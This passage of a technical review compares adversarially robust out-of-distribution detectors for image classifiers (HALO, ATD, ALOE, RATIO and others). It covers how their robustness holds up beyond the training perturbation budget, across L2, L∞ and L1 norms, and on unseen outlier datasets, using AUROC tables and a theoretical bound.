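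Real detectors behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that raising HALO's β from 3 to 6 made it more robust to two-sided attacks but less robust to either one-sided attack, probably because its clean AUROC was lower.

HALO's advantage over TRADES on CIFAR-100 also disappeared under a stronger attack. On clean images, HALO's average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.776, against 0.663 for TRADES. Under one-sided attacks at 8/255, HALO scored 0.523 whether the ID or the OOD images were attacked, while TRADES scored 0.473 and 0.487 respectively. Under the two-sided attack, TRADES was slightly ahead, at 0.324 against 0.303, though a separate comparison over three runs with adjusted settings gave both about 0.30. HALO's lead at one attack strength therefore need not hold at a greater one.

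The invented example assumes that each additional 1/255 of perturbation shifts the score by the same amount. Training gives no reason to expect this above 8/255, because the inner maximum in both losses is taken only over perturbations up to that size. Neither method provides a certificate, which would prove a bound on the score within that range.

Every detector fails if the perturbation budget is large enough. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any image the same plain grey, so no detector can tell an ID image from an OOD one. A useful test therefore measures how fast robustness declines as perturbations grow, while the subject of the picture is still recognisable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues show that attacks at 8/255 leave CIFAR images looking essentially unchanged, so somewhat larger attacks are realistic.

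### ATD at half its training budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested their detectors at both 8/255 and 4/255. The clean AUROCs are the same in both sets of results, which indicates that they did not retrain the networks for 4/255. They state a training budget of 8/255 for the earlier defences. They don't state one separately for ATD, but it was presumably the same.

The table gives average AUROC over eight OOD datasets with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. It includes ATD, ALOE and two classifiers trained on attacked ID images but no outliers. The two classifiers get their OOD score from OpenMax, which replaces the softmax with an estimate that reserves some probability for an unknown class. ALOE uses the softmax score.

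| Detector | Clean | Two-sided, 4/255 | ID-side, 8/255 | OOD-side, 8/255 | Two-sided, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.883 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.633 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| Standard adversarial training with OpenMax | 0.805 | 0.489 | 0.468 | 0.508 | 0.208 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.373 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |

ATD scored much higher than the others at both budgets, even though it was tested with a longer attack at 8/255, using 100 PGD steps instead of 10. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, lowered ATD's two-sided AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688, so the 8/255 result seems reliable.

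The figure of 0.883 at 4/255 is not evidence of transfer, because every perturbation within 4/255 is also within the training budget of 8/255, and a thorough attack can never do less damage when its budget grows. The result does show how quickly robustness declines as the attack budget approaches the one used in training.

ATD's AUROC falls faster as the perturbation grows. It dropped by 0.060 over the first 4/255 of a two-sided attack and by 0.190 over the next 4/255. HAT with OpenMax declined more evenly, by 0.188 and then 0.218. Part of the difference comes from how AUROC is calculated, because when ID and OOD scores barely overlap, as ATD's do on clean images, a small shift in scores changes the order of few ID-OOD pairs.

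The one-sided attacks give a rough check on whether an attack shifts scores in proportion to its budget. If it does, and shifts both sides equally, a two-sided attack at 4/255 should lower AUROC as much as a one-sided attack at 8/255, because the total shift is the same. This prediction fits the two OpenMax detectors well. HAT's two-sided AUROC at 4/255 was 0.633, between its one-sided results of 0.613 and 0.648, and the same holds for standard adversarial training. ATD's AUROC was 0.883 under the two-sided attack at 4/255 but 0.837 and 0.862 under the one-sided attacks at 8/255, so its scores seem to shift slightly more than in proportion to the budget.

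ALOE departs from proportionality in the opposite direction. Its AUROC under the two-sided attack at 4/255 was 0.373, much lower than under either one-sided attack at 8/255. The ID-side attack seems to do nearly all its damage within the first 4/255, since it lowered ALOE's AUROC to 0.667 at 4/255 and to 0.664 at 8/255.

The curves differ in shape, so extrapolating past 8/255 is risky. If ATD's two-sided AUROC kept falling by 0.190 for every additional 4/255, it would reach about 0.50, no better than guessing, at 12/255. It would reach that level at a smaller perturbation if the decline sped up further, or at a larger one if the decline levelled off as ALOE's did.

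As the proportionality check might suggest, a two-sided attack at 8/255 can substitute for a one-sided attack at 16/255, but only if the score keeps shifting at the same rate. The two-sided attack moves each image by at most 8/255, which is within the range that training covers, while the one-sided attack takes images outside that range.

### What the helper examples predict above 8/255

HALO's helper term is a reason to expect a faster decline outside the training range, at least on ID images. Suppose HALO assigns "horse" a probability of 0.9 on a clean ID image of a horse and, because of the KL term, close to that after a perturbation δ at the edge of the budget. If the ordinary classifier labels the perturbed image "deer", the helper term trains HALO to predict "deer" at 2δ. Suppose HALO learns to assign "deer" a probability of 0.9 there.

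The classifier is confident at both δ and 2δ, so the detector accepts the image at either point. Somewhere between them, "horse" and "deer" must be equally probable, at up to 0.5 each. A softmax-based OOD score would be at least 0.5 there, compared with 0.1 at δ or 2δ. An ID-side attacker with a budget of 12/255 may be able to stop near this point and make the detector reject the horse. Without the helper term, the classifier might still give "horse" a high probability at that distance.

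This does not imply complete failure, because the score at such a tie can be well below its maximum, which is 0.9 for ten classes. HALO also has a better clean AUROC with the helper than without it, which may keep it ahead at budgets somewhat above 8/255. The argument is about how quickly HALO's robustness declines, which could be tested directly by comparing HALO with and without the helper at several budgets above 8/255. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that comparison only at 8/255.

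On the OOD side there is less reason to expect a sharp decline, because HALO builds helpers only for ID images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did try adding them for training outliers as well. A network learned to give each doubly perturbed outlier the same class probabilities that the ordinary classifier gave it after a single perturbation. All the AUROCs fell:

| HALO on CIFAR-10, attacks at 8/255 | Clean | ID-side | OOD-side | Two-sided |
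|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers for ID images only | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Helpers for ID images and outliers | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.764 | 0.511 |

They suggest that ID test images closely match the ID training images, whereas new OOD images may look different from the training outliers. A wide region of robustness around each training outlier may then help the detector recognise new outliers, and helper examples shrink that region. If so, a margin that looks excessive on the training data is useful even against perturbations of the size used in training. This explanation remains a hypothesis. The two versions share the same settings but are not perfectly matched, because the one with outlier helpers classified fewer attacked ID images correctly (42.8% against 47.6%).

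ATD's feature extractor is a HAT network, so ATD inherits some of the same limit. The effect is harder to predict than for HALO because ATD's discriminator learns its own boundary between ID and OOD features. But the discriminator still depends heavily on the stability of the features it receives, as shown by ATD's near-total failure with an ordinary extractor.

### HALO's sweep over budgets

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO and the other detectors on CIFAR-10 over a range of perturbation sizes, with attacks on the in-distribution inputs, the OOD inputs, or both. HALO had the highest AUROC in every case except attacks on only the OOD inputs at 1/255, where ATOM was slightly better.

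That exception lies below the training budget of 8/255 and fits the example of the wide-gap and steady detectors. ATOM had a higher average clean AUROC than HALO (0.967 versus 0.911), and a perturbation of 1/255 is too small to cancel that advantage. By 8/255, HALO was ahead under the OOD-side attack, at 0.796 versus 0.646 for ATOM. The sweep below 8/255 therefore shows where HALO overtakes a detector with better clean performance, but like the ATD test at 4/255, it doesn't cover perturbations outside the training range.

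Above 8/255, the claim is again about rank. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe HALO as best at "all reasonable attack strengths", but don't give a numerical range. A detector can rank first even with an AUROC below 0.5 if the others score lower. The ranking therefore doesn't show how much of HALO's robustness at 8/255 survives a stronger attack, and it doesn't contradict the expectation of a faster decline. Testing that expectation would require HALO's AUROCs above 8/255 and, ideally, those of a version trained at the larger budget.

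On CIFAR-100, HALO led except under strong attacks on both ID and OOD images. In the comparison with TRADES, this weakness already appears at 8/255, so exceeding the training budget cannot fully explain it. No method in that comparison reached a two-sided AUROC of 0.5 on any OOD dataset. Their ranking under these attacks therefore matters little, since all of them performed worse than chance.

Reducing the budget in both training and testing doesn't solve the problem either. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a budget of only 2/255 with TinyImageNet as the ID data, and HALO's average two-sided AUROC was 0.382, compared with 0.618 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A budget that is modest for one ID dataset can therefore severely impair detection on another.

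### ALOE at 1/255 and at 8/255

ALOE's two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.913 when Chen and colleagues tested it at 1/255, but 0.287 in the 2022 re-test at 8/255. This at first seems to show that the detector's robustness failed to transfer to larger perturbations.

But the re-test used a different network, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained "all the defenses" at 8/255, the same budget they used in testing. They also say that they followed each method's original guidelines, and ALOE's default budget was 1/255, but their explicit statement about the budget settles which one they used. The re-test therefore shows that ALOE is weakly robust at its training budget, but not how an ALOE detector trained at 1/255 responds to larger perturbations.

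Lyons Keenan and colleagues also retrained ALOE at 8/255 and found an average two-sided AUROC of 0.359. They used different training outliers and test datasets from the 2022 set-up, so the similar result makes it less likely that a fault in that set-up was responsible. ALOE's original results at 1/255 were real, but they did not hold under a larger attack, even when ALOE was trained at the same perturbation size as the attack.

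In their appendix, Chen and colleagues report that ALOE's average two-sided AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 0.833 at 2/255, 0.735 at 3/255 and 0.755 at 4/255. If these results came from a single network trained at 1/255, they would show substantial transfer to perturbations up to four times the size used in training.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained ALOE for each budget, but the figures suggest that they did. A fixed network cannot do better against a thorough attack at 4/255 than at 3/255, yet ALOE's AUROC rose by 0.02, and that of the version with clean outliers rose from 0.544 to 0.592. The detectors without adversarial training, whose training doesn't depend on a budget, all declined slightly. The rises could also be due to a weak attack, since the attack used only ten steps. In either case, the appendix can't be used to test whether robustness transfers from small perturbations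 to large ones.

Such a test could train one detector at 4/255 and another at 8/255, attack both at 8/255 and measure the difference. No such test of ATD, HALO or ALOE has been found. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) tests attacks at 16/255, but on AROS, a detector trained without outlier images.

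## RATIO and the change from one norm to another

ATOM, ATD and HALO train against L∞ attacks, while RATIO ("robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution") trains against L2 attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested RATIO's classifier in both norms but its detector only in L2, so any estimate of the detector's robustness to L∞ attacks has to rely on geometry and on experiments with classifiers. Both suggest that robustness transfers partially between L2 and L∞. The classifier experiments also suggest that L∞ training gives almost no protection against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels.

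### How the L∞ and L2 budgets overlap

An L∞ attack at 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, which gives the perturbation an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74. Even random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, has an L2 length of about 1.0. Both are well outside an L2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, which is a common choice for CIFAR-10.

The L2 budget also allows perturbations that the L∞ budget forbids, such as changing one value by 128/255. Neither kind of robustness therefore guarantees much of the other:

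- **From L2 to L∞:** an attack that changes every value equally stays within an L2 budget of 128/255 only if each change is at most 128/√3072, or 2.3, steps of 1/255. Robustness in L2 at 128/255 therefore guarantees L∞ robustness only to about 2.3/255.
- **From L∞ to L2:** an L2 attacker can spend the whole budget on one value. Robustness in L∞ at 8/255 therefore guarantees L2 robustness only to 8/255, or 0.03.

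Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, give the general condition under which neither of two norms' perturbation sets contains the other. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR, this holds for L2 budgets between 0.03 and 1.74, a range that includes all the L2 budgets RATIO uses on CIFAR. They also found that networks with certificates in one norm had no useful guarantees in others.

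Whether an L∞ or an L2 attack does more damage depends on how many values the score uses. An L∞ attack shifts a linear score by its budget times the sum of the absolute weights. An L2 attack shifts it by its budget times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The table shows these shifts, in units of 1/255, for a score that gives a weight of 1 to some values and 0 to the rest. It ignores the limits of the colour range.

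| Values the score depends on | Change to each value, L2 at 128/255 | Score shift, L2 at 128/255 | Score shift, L∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 8 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 128 |
| 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 3,072 | 2.3 | 7,094 | 24,576 |

If the score depends on only one value, the L2 attack moves it 16 times as far as the L∞ attack, but if it depends equally on all values, the L∞ attack moves it about 3.5 times as far as the L2 attack. Both attacks move the score equally far when it depends equally on 256 values, a twelfth of those in the image.

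The same arithmetic shows why L∞ training can leave a detector open to L2 attacks. Suppose one score puts a weight of 1 on each of 256 values, and another puts a weight of 256 on a single value. An L∞ attack at 8/255 shifts both scores by 2,048, so L∞ training doesn't favor the first. But an L2 attack at 128/255 shifts the first by 2,048 and the second by 32,768, which is 16 times as far.

### RATIO's L2 training and detection tests

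RATIO minimises the same two-sided loss as ALOE, but with L2 budgets that can differ between ID images and outliers. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Augustin and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and used budgets of 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images and 1.0 for outliers. They also trained on Restricted ImageNet, which groups larger photographs into nine broad classes, with the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers. For this dataset, the budgets were 1.75 or 3.5 for ID images and 7.0 for outliers.

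The budgets are seven times as large because the images are seven times as wide and as high, so changing every value by the same amount gives a perturbation seven times as long in L2. A detector that is fully robust at either L2 outlier budget is therefore also robust to L∞ perturbations of up to about 4.6/255.

In L2, PGD also divides the whole gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each gradient value, so input values with larger gradients change more. If the perturbation becomes longer than the budget, the projection shrinks all of it by the same factor. With a budget of 1.0, for example, the projection multiplies a perturbation of length 1.25 by 0.8.

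To test detection, Augustin and colleagues scored each image by its largest class probability and attacked only the OOD images, using an L2 budget of 1.0, 100 steps and five restarts. The AUROCs in the table are averages over six OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Training | L2 budget, ID images | L2 budget, outliers | Clean AUROC | AUROC under OOD-side L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
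| Ordinary | none | no outliers | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier exposure | none | unattacked | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | no outliers | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| ACET | none | 1.0 | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| RATIO | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.956 | 0.836 |
| RATIO | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.843 |

The attack uses the same norm and budget as RATIO's training on outliers, so the test shows that robustness carries over to new images but does not show whether it carries over to a new norm. RATIO's small lead over ACET is also uncertain, because ACET used a smaller network after its training proved unstable with the larger one.

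Two of the six OOD datasets contain only noise, which raises the average. For RATIO with an ID budget of 0.25, AUROC under attack was 0.998 on uniform noise but averaged 0.79 on the four sets of photographs. The difference is larger with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. AUROC under attack then averaged 0.545 over all six datasets but 0.41 over the photographs, and it was 0.289 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. RATIO is therefore not reliably robust even in the norm it was trained on, which limits how much robustness could transfer to another norm.

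Even with half the training budget and no outliers, adversarial training on ID images reached 0.574 under the OOD-side attack. In HALO's L∞ comparison, robustness from TRADES also transferred from ID-side to OOD-side attacks, so this kind of transfer does not seem to depend on the norm.

Augustin and colleagues report no detection results under L∞ or L1 attacks, or under attacks limited by a perceptual distance, which estimates how different two images look to people. They also did not attack ID images in any norm to make the detector reject them. They measured confidence on Tiny Images under L2 attacks of increasing size and found that only RATIO and ACET avoided overconfidence. But those images come from the same collection as the training outliers, and average confidence does not show how well a detector separates OOD from ID images.

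At an L2 distance of 1.0, attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images begin to produce recognisable features of the target class, so Augustin and colleagues question whether training should enforce robustness beyond that distance. A large L2 attack can make an outlier partly resemble an in-distribution class, and a detector that then accepts it is not clearly wrong.

Every L∞ perturbation up to 4.6/255 also fits within RATIO's L2 budget of 1.0 for outliers. If the L2 attack came close to the worst case, RATIO's average AUROC on the same datasets should therefore stay at about 0.84 or higher when outliers are attacked with L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. This prediction does not extend to 8/255, where perturbations can exceed the L2 budget.

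### L∞ and L1 attacks on RATIO's classifier

RATIO's published L∞ results come from attacks on the classifier, not the detector, and give the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.0 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.7 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial training, ID budget 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
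| RATIO, ID budget 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 37.7 |
| RATIO, ID budget 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 34.2 | 29.2 |

Adding attacked outliers to L2 adversarial training raised accuracy under L∞ attacks from 30.6% to 37.7%, although neither network had trained on such attacks. Augustin and colleagues suggest that attacking outliers teaches the network to ignore irrelevant features, which also helps on ID images. ACET's results support this explanation, because it kept some robustness on ID images without attacking any in training. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 (13.7% to 18.5%) and SVHN (27.6% to 28.2%).

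Training directly against L∞ attacks gives better robustness to them than RATIO does. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested RATIO's network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It classified 37.7% correctly under L∞ attack at 8/255, compared with 50.9% for a network of the same type trained against that attack.

They also tested RATIO in L1, which measures the sum of the absolute changes, with a limit of 12, enough to move 12 colour values from 0 to 1. RATIO's accuracy was 31.2%, slightly above the 27.0% of a network trained on L2 attacks without outliers. Three more epochs of training on L1 and L∞ attacks raised RATIO's L1 accuracy to 54.1% and its L∞ accuracy to 47.2%, while its L2 accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.4%. Much of the original gap between its L2 accuracy and its accuracy in the other two norms therefore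 came from not training on L1 and L∞ attacks.

The classification results also allow a rough comparison of attack strength between the norms. For every network in the table, an L∞ attack at 8/255 did somewhat more damage than an L2 attack at 1.0. On SVHN, the two did similar damage to RATIO. If this also holds for detection, an L∞ attack at 8/255 on out-of-distribution inputs would be about as strong as the L2 attack that RATIO's training covers.

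Even so, RATIO's detector would probably degrade more under the L∞ attack than under the L2 attack. In the classification tests, both attacks were outside the range of RATIO's training on ID images. In a detection test, the L2 attack at 1.0 would be within the range of its training on outliers, but many of the L∞ perturbations would not.

### Predictions from classifiers trained in several norms

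Results from classifiers trained against perturbations in different norms suggest which changes of norm are likely to reduce robustness the most. Croce and Hein trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy, in percent, under attacks in each norm.

| Training norm | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
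| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 |
| L1 and L∞ (E-AT) | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 |

The L∞-trained network did better under L2 attack than under the L∞ attack it was trained on, but only because the L2 attack was weaker. Under L2 attack, it reached 87% of the L2-trained network's accuracy, while the L2-trained network reached 57% of its accuracy under L∞ attack. Under L1 attack, the L∞-trained network reached only about a tenth of the L1-trained network's accuracy.

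If detectors behave like classifiers, HALO and ATD should keep much of their robustness under L2 attacks of about 0.5 but almost none under L1 attacks that concentrate on a few input values. RATIO should lose more robustness when the attack changes to L∞ at 8/255, but its larger perturbation budget for outliers should limit the loss on them.

These predictions are uncertain because transfer also depends on the network's design. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet classifiers that the same group had trained against L∞ attacks: a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Their accuracies under L∞ attack at 4/255 were almost equal (36.7% and 35.6%), but under L2 attack at 2.0 the convolutional network scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. A result for one detector design may therefore not hold for another, even with the same training norm.

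Training on several norms can reduce the problem. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran L1, L2 and L∞ attacks on each training image and trained on the strongest. Maini and colleagues (2020) combined the three into a single attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the most damaging one. They reported that their model correctly classified 47.0% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks in all three norms, but Croce and Hein's stronger attacks lowered the figure to 41.4%. Testing a detector in several norms would require equally strong attacks in each.

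Croce and Hein's method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only L1 and L∞ attacks. A linear classifier's decision boundary is flat, so if it does not cross either the L1 or the L∞ set of perturbations, it also cannot cross any line segment between them. With an L1 budget of 12 and an L∞ budget of 8/255, this guarantees L2 robustness to about √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61. Without a flat boundary, the guarantee would be only 0.22.

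The prediction held up well for neural networks, even though they are not linear. E-AT reached 66.4% under L2 attack without training on L2 attacks, compared with 68.7% for direct L2 training. This is strong evidence of transfer to an unseen norm, although L2 lies between the two norms used in training. The same approach could be applied to RATIO's loss, which, as Augustin and colleagues note, allows different threat models for ID images and outliers.

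Robustness in several norms also helped against attacks that no norm describes well. Croce and Hein tested larger networks on eight unseen attacks, including small patches, fog, snow and elastic warping. Average accuracy was 12.2% after ordinary training, 30.5% after L∞ training, 29.6% after L2 training and 40.4% after E-AT. But if the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each image, accuracy fell to 2.0% after L∞ training, 4.5% after L2 training and 15.9% after E-AT.

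Some transfer was also negative, as in Kang and colleagues' tests. L∞ training raised accuracy under the snow attack from 3.9% to 35.9% but lowered it under the fog attack from 47.3% to 36.0%. An average over many attacks can hide such losses.

### L2 tests of other detectors

Comparisons between detectors have tended to use a single norm. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, for example, compared HALO with ALOE instead of RATIO because HALO and ALOE both use L∞. The AROS paper includes an L2 test, but AROS trains without outlier images, so the test does not show how adversarial outlier training transfers.

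Recent L2 tests of related systems are also hard to apply to RATIO. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector that finds defects in industrial products by comparing parts of an image with a few defect-free examples, using features from a fixed, pre-trained network. Their defence shifts the image by a few pixels and passes the features through a small network trained to remove the effects of attacks. Their main tests use L∞, but they also report a smaller drop in performance under an L2 attack at 64/255.

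They attribute this smaller drop to a weaker attack, not to robustness in L2. The perturbation sizes support that explanation. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 budget of 64/255 spread evenly changes each value by less than a fifth of one colour step, while an L∞ attack at 8/255 can change each value by eight steps.

*USAD* (2026) introduces a method that performed well against both L∞ and L2 attacks, but it tests whether a batch of images contains adversarial examples. In L2 tests on CIFAR-10, it detected nearly all attacked batches of 50 images at the larger budgets. An OOD detector's task is harder in one respect, because it must classify each image on its own. It must also accept attacked ID images and flag attacked OOD images, so detecting an attack is not enough.

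## ATD, ALOE and HALO tested on outlier datasets they never saw

A detector can face unfamiliar images as well as unfamiliar perturbations, because the OOD images it receives after training come from different sources than its training outliers. Training with outliers helps on datasets the detector never saw, but the results vary greatly between test sets. In one comparison at 8/255, ATD's AUROC under a two-sided attack was 0.955 on handwritten digits and 0.350 on CIFAR-100. ALOE and ATD can fail even without an attack when the new images differ from the ID data only in the classes they show.

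### ALOE's bound on the error for new outliers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the ALOE paper, give a theoretical reason to expect robustness on new outliers. It comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and used on another. For a detector G that either accepts or flags each image, they define the robust error as

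R(G) = ½ · (share of ID images that an attack can get flagged) + ½ · (share of outliers that an attack can get accepted)

Call this R_train when the outliers come from the training collection and R_new when they come from the new one. For every detector G in a given family,

R_new(G) ≤ (lowest R_new in the family) + R_train(G) + ½ · d

The divergence d measures how differently the two outlier collections rank the detectors in the family. Let m(G) be the share of outliers that an attack can get G to accept. Then

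d = max over pairs G, G′ of { [m_new(G) − m_new(G′)] − [m_train(G) − m_train(G′)] }

Suppose the family has only two detectors, G and G′, and neither makes errors on ID images. Under attack, G misses 10% of the training outliers and G′ misses 30%, so training selects G. On the new outliers, G misses 40% and G′ misses 20%. The divergence is (0.4 − 0.2) − (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.4. The bound is the sum of the lowest R_new (0.10), R_train(G) (0.05) and half the divergence (0.20), which is 0.35. The actual R_new(G) is 0.20.

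In the proof, the ID images are the same in training and testing, so only the outlier half of the error can change. The gap in error between G and the best detector can therefore grow by at most half of d when new outliers replace the training ones.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bound with a two-dimensional example. ID points fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, training outliers fill a disc of the same size around (0, 3), and new outliers fill another around (3, 0). An attacker can move any point by 0.1, and a detector flags every point at a distance of at least r from the origin. An attack can push ID points out to 1.1 and pull training outliers in to 1.9, so training leaves only detectors with r between 1.1 and 1.9. These detectors also work on the new outliers, which lie at the same distances from the origin as the training outliers. The two outlier discs don't overlap, but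 d is zero because the detectors depend only on distance from the origin.

Moving the new disc to (2.5, 0) breaks the match. A detector with r = 1.8 still has no error in training, but an attack can make it accept about 12% of the new outliers, which gives an error of 0.06. The divergence is now about 0.31, so the bound is about 0.16. The bound is loose because the maximum also includes values of r above 1.9, which would be ruled out in training.

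The bound also gives a reason to attack the training outliers. If training uses only clean outliers, the same argument bounds the error only on new outliers that are also clean.

### Why the divergence is hard to check

Nobody can measure d in advance for the outliers a deployed detector will meet without a sample of them, which nobody has. Even a sample would not be enough to guarantee that d is small, because d is a maximum over all pairs of detectors, each under its worst attack. A search might find a pair that proves d is at least 0.4, for instance, but an upper limit requires proof that no pair exceeds it.

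For neural networks, the maximum may also be too large to be useful. Suppose the family includes one network that robustly flags the training outliers but accepts all the new ones, and another that does the reverse. Then d = (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2, and the bound is at least 1, which every detector satisfies. A network flexible enough to tell the two collections apart under attack could do either. The bound is informative in the disc example because the family is restricted.

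Chen and colleagues don't estimate d for any real pair of datasets. Their theorem states what would have to be true for robustness to transfer, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### ALOE on unseen datasets at 1/255

The tests at 1/255 fit the theory well. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data, trained on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and tested on six other outlier datasets. The table gives AUROC under a two-sided attack for three versions of the training. All three attack the ID images in the same way and differ only in how they treat outliers.

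| Test outliers | No outliers | Clean outliers | Attacked outliers (ALOE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.933 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 0.678 | 0.820 | 0.913 |
| iSUN | 0.649 | 0.811 | 0.905 |
| Textures | 0.632 | 0.712 | 0.927 |
| Places365 | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.881 |
| SVHN | 0.659 | 0.786 | 0.917 |

Training on clean outliers raised AUROC on every dataset, and attacking those outliers during training raised it by a further 0.08 to 0.21. The methods ranked in the same order on all six datasets with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, although ALOE's AUROCs were lower there, from 0.514 on iSUN to 0.767 on cropped LSUN. Each figure comes from a single run, but twelve comparisons in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

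Tiny Images is a broad collection of web pictures, which probably makes this test easier than one with narrower training outliers. The perturbation budget is also very small. Chen and colleagues also state in this version of the paper that they trained separate networks for each budget, so ALOE's results at 2/255 to 4/255 don't test transfer to larger perturbations.

### Five detectors on six test sets at 8/255

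Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran a harder comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, TIN597 as the training outliers and a two-sided attack at 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 50 epochs, using the same attack budget as in the test. Two of the detectors below, TRADES and OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), train without outliers. OSAD trains on attacked ID images and adds layers that clean up the network's features. All the detectors except ATD use the same entropy-based score.

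| Test outliers | TRADES | OSAD | ALOE | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.445 | 0.332 | 0.319 | 0.350 | 0.489 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.492 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.406 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | 0.518 | 0.450 | 0.351 | 0.376 | 0.619 |
| Textures | 0.481 | 0.431 | 0.356 | 0.460 | 0.706 |
| Places365 | 0.492 | 0.377 | 0.359 | 0.388 | 0.550 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.414 | 0.955 | 0.771 |
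| Average | 0.461 | 0.396 | 0.359 | 0.489 | 0.618 |
| Average without MNIST | 0.486 | 0.393 | 0.349 | 0.396 | 0.588 |

On all five photographic datasets, HALO ranks first, TRADES second and ALOE last. On MNIST, ATD ranks first and TRADES last. The divergence is meant to capture this kind of change in ranking, although AUROC is not the error in the bound and five detectors are only a small part of a whole family. The training outliers seem to represent other photographs fairly well but digits poorly.

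TinyImageNet is probably the test set most like TIN597, though the two share no images. If unfamiliar outliers were the main problem, the detectors should do much better on TinyImageNet than on the other photo datasets. But ALOE scored 0.358 on TinyImageNet, close to its average of 0.349 across all five datasets, and HALO did better on Textures and SVHN than on TinyImageNet.

Under the bound, a small divergence helps little when the error on the training outliers is already high. ALOE's low scores at 8/255 therefore look more like a failure to become robust in the first place than a failure to transfer between outlier datasets.

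Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only when the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers. ALOE's result on TinyImageNet suggests that a close resemblance is not enough at this budget.

Similarity to the training outliers matters more when there is no attack. Ordinary outlier exposure had a clean AUROC of 0.9997 on TinyImageNet but 0.906 on CIFAR-100, although both are near-OOD. It may have learned a cue that TIN597 and TinyImageNet share, such as how the images were downsized. A two-sided attack reduced its AUROC to 0.0001 on both datasets. HALO's clean scores were closer together, at 0.907 and 0.834.

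### How one easy dataset changes the averages

ATD's average of 0.489 is higher than TRADES's 0.461 only because of MNIST. TRADES did better on all five photographic datasets, and without MNIST it averages 0.486 to ATD's 0.396.

MNIST digits are an easy test for ATD because they look nothing like CIFAR photographs. ATD's clean AUROC on MNIST was 0.996, and the two-sided attack lowered it by only 0.041, compared with 0.452 on CIFAR-100. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's training has overfitted to images as simple as MNIST's. Whatever the cause, including MNIST makes ATD appear more robust on average.

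Including MNIST also shrinks HALO's lead over ATD when both methods use extra ID images, a different ResNet and 400 epochs of training. The lead is 0.017 averaged over all six datasets but 0.073 without MNIST (0.591 for HALO and 0.518 for ATD). ATD improved on every test set with this setup, and its average over the photographs rose by 0.12. More or better ID data can therefore improve robustness on unseen outliers, although the changes in network and training time may account for part of this gain.

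An easy dataset can make a method look worse as well as better. Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare HALO with the best other robust detector on each dataset and report an average improvement of 5.44 AUROC points, on a scale of 100, under two-sided attacks. That average includes the easy MNIST dataset, where HALO scores 18.36 points below ATD. Over the other five datasets, the average improvement is 10.2 points.

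Results on MNIST may be less stable too. Under an ID-side attack, HALO scored 0.824 on MNIST in the main comparison but averaged 0.780 over three runs with the same settings. On each of the other datasets, the two figures differ by less than 0.01.

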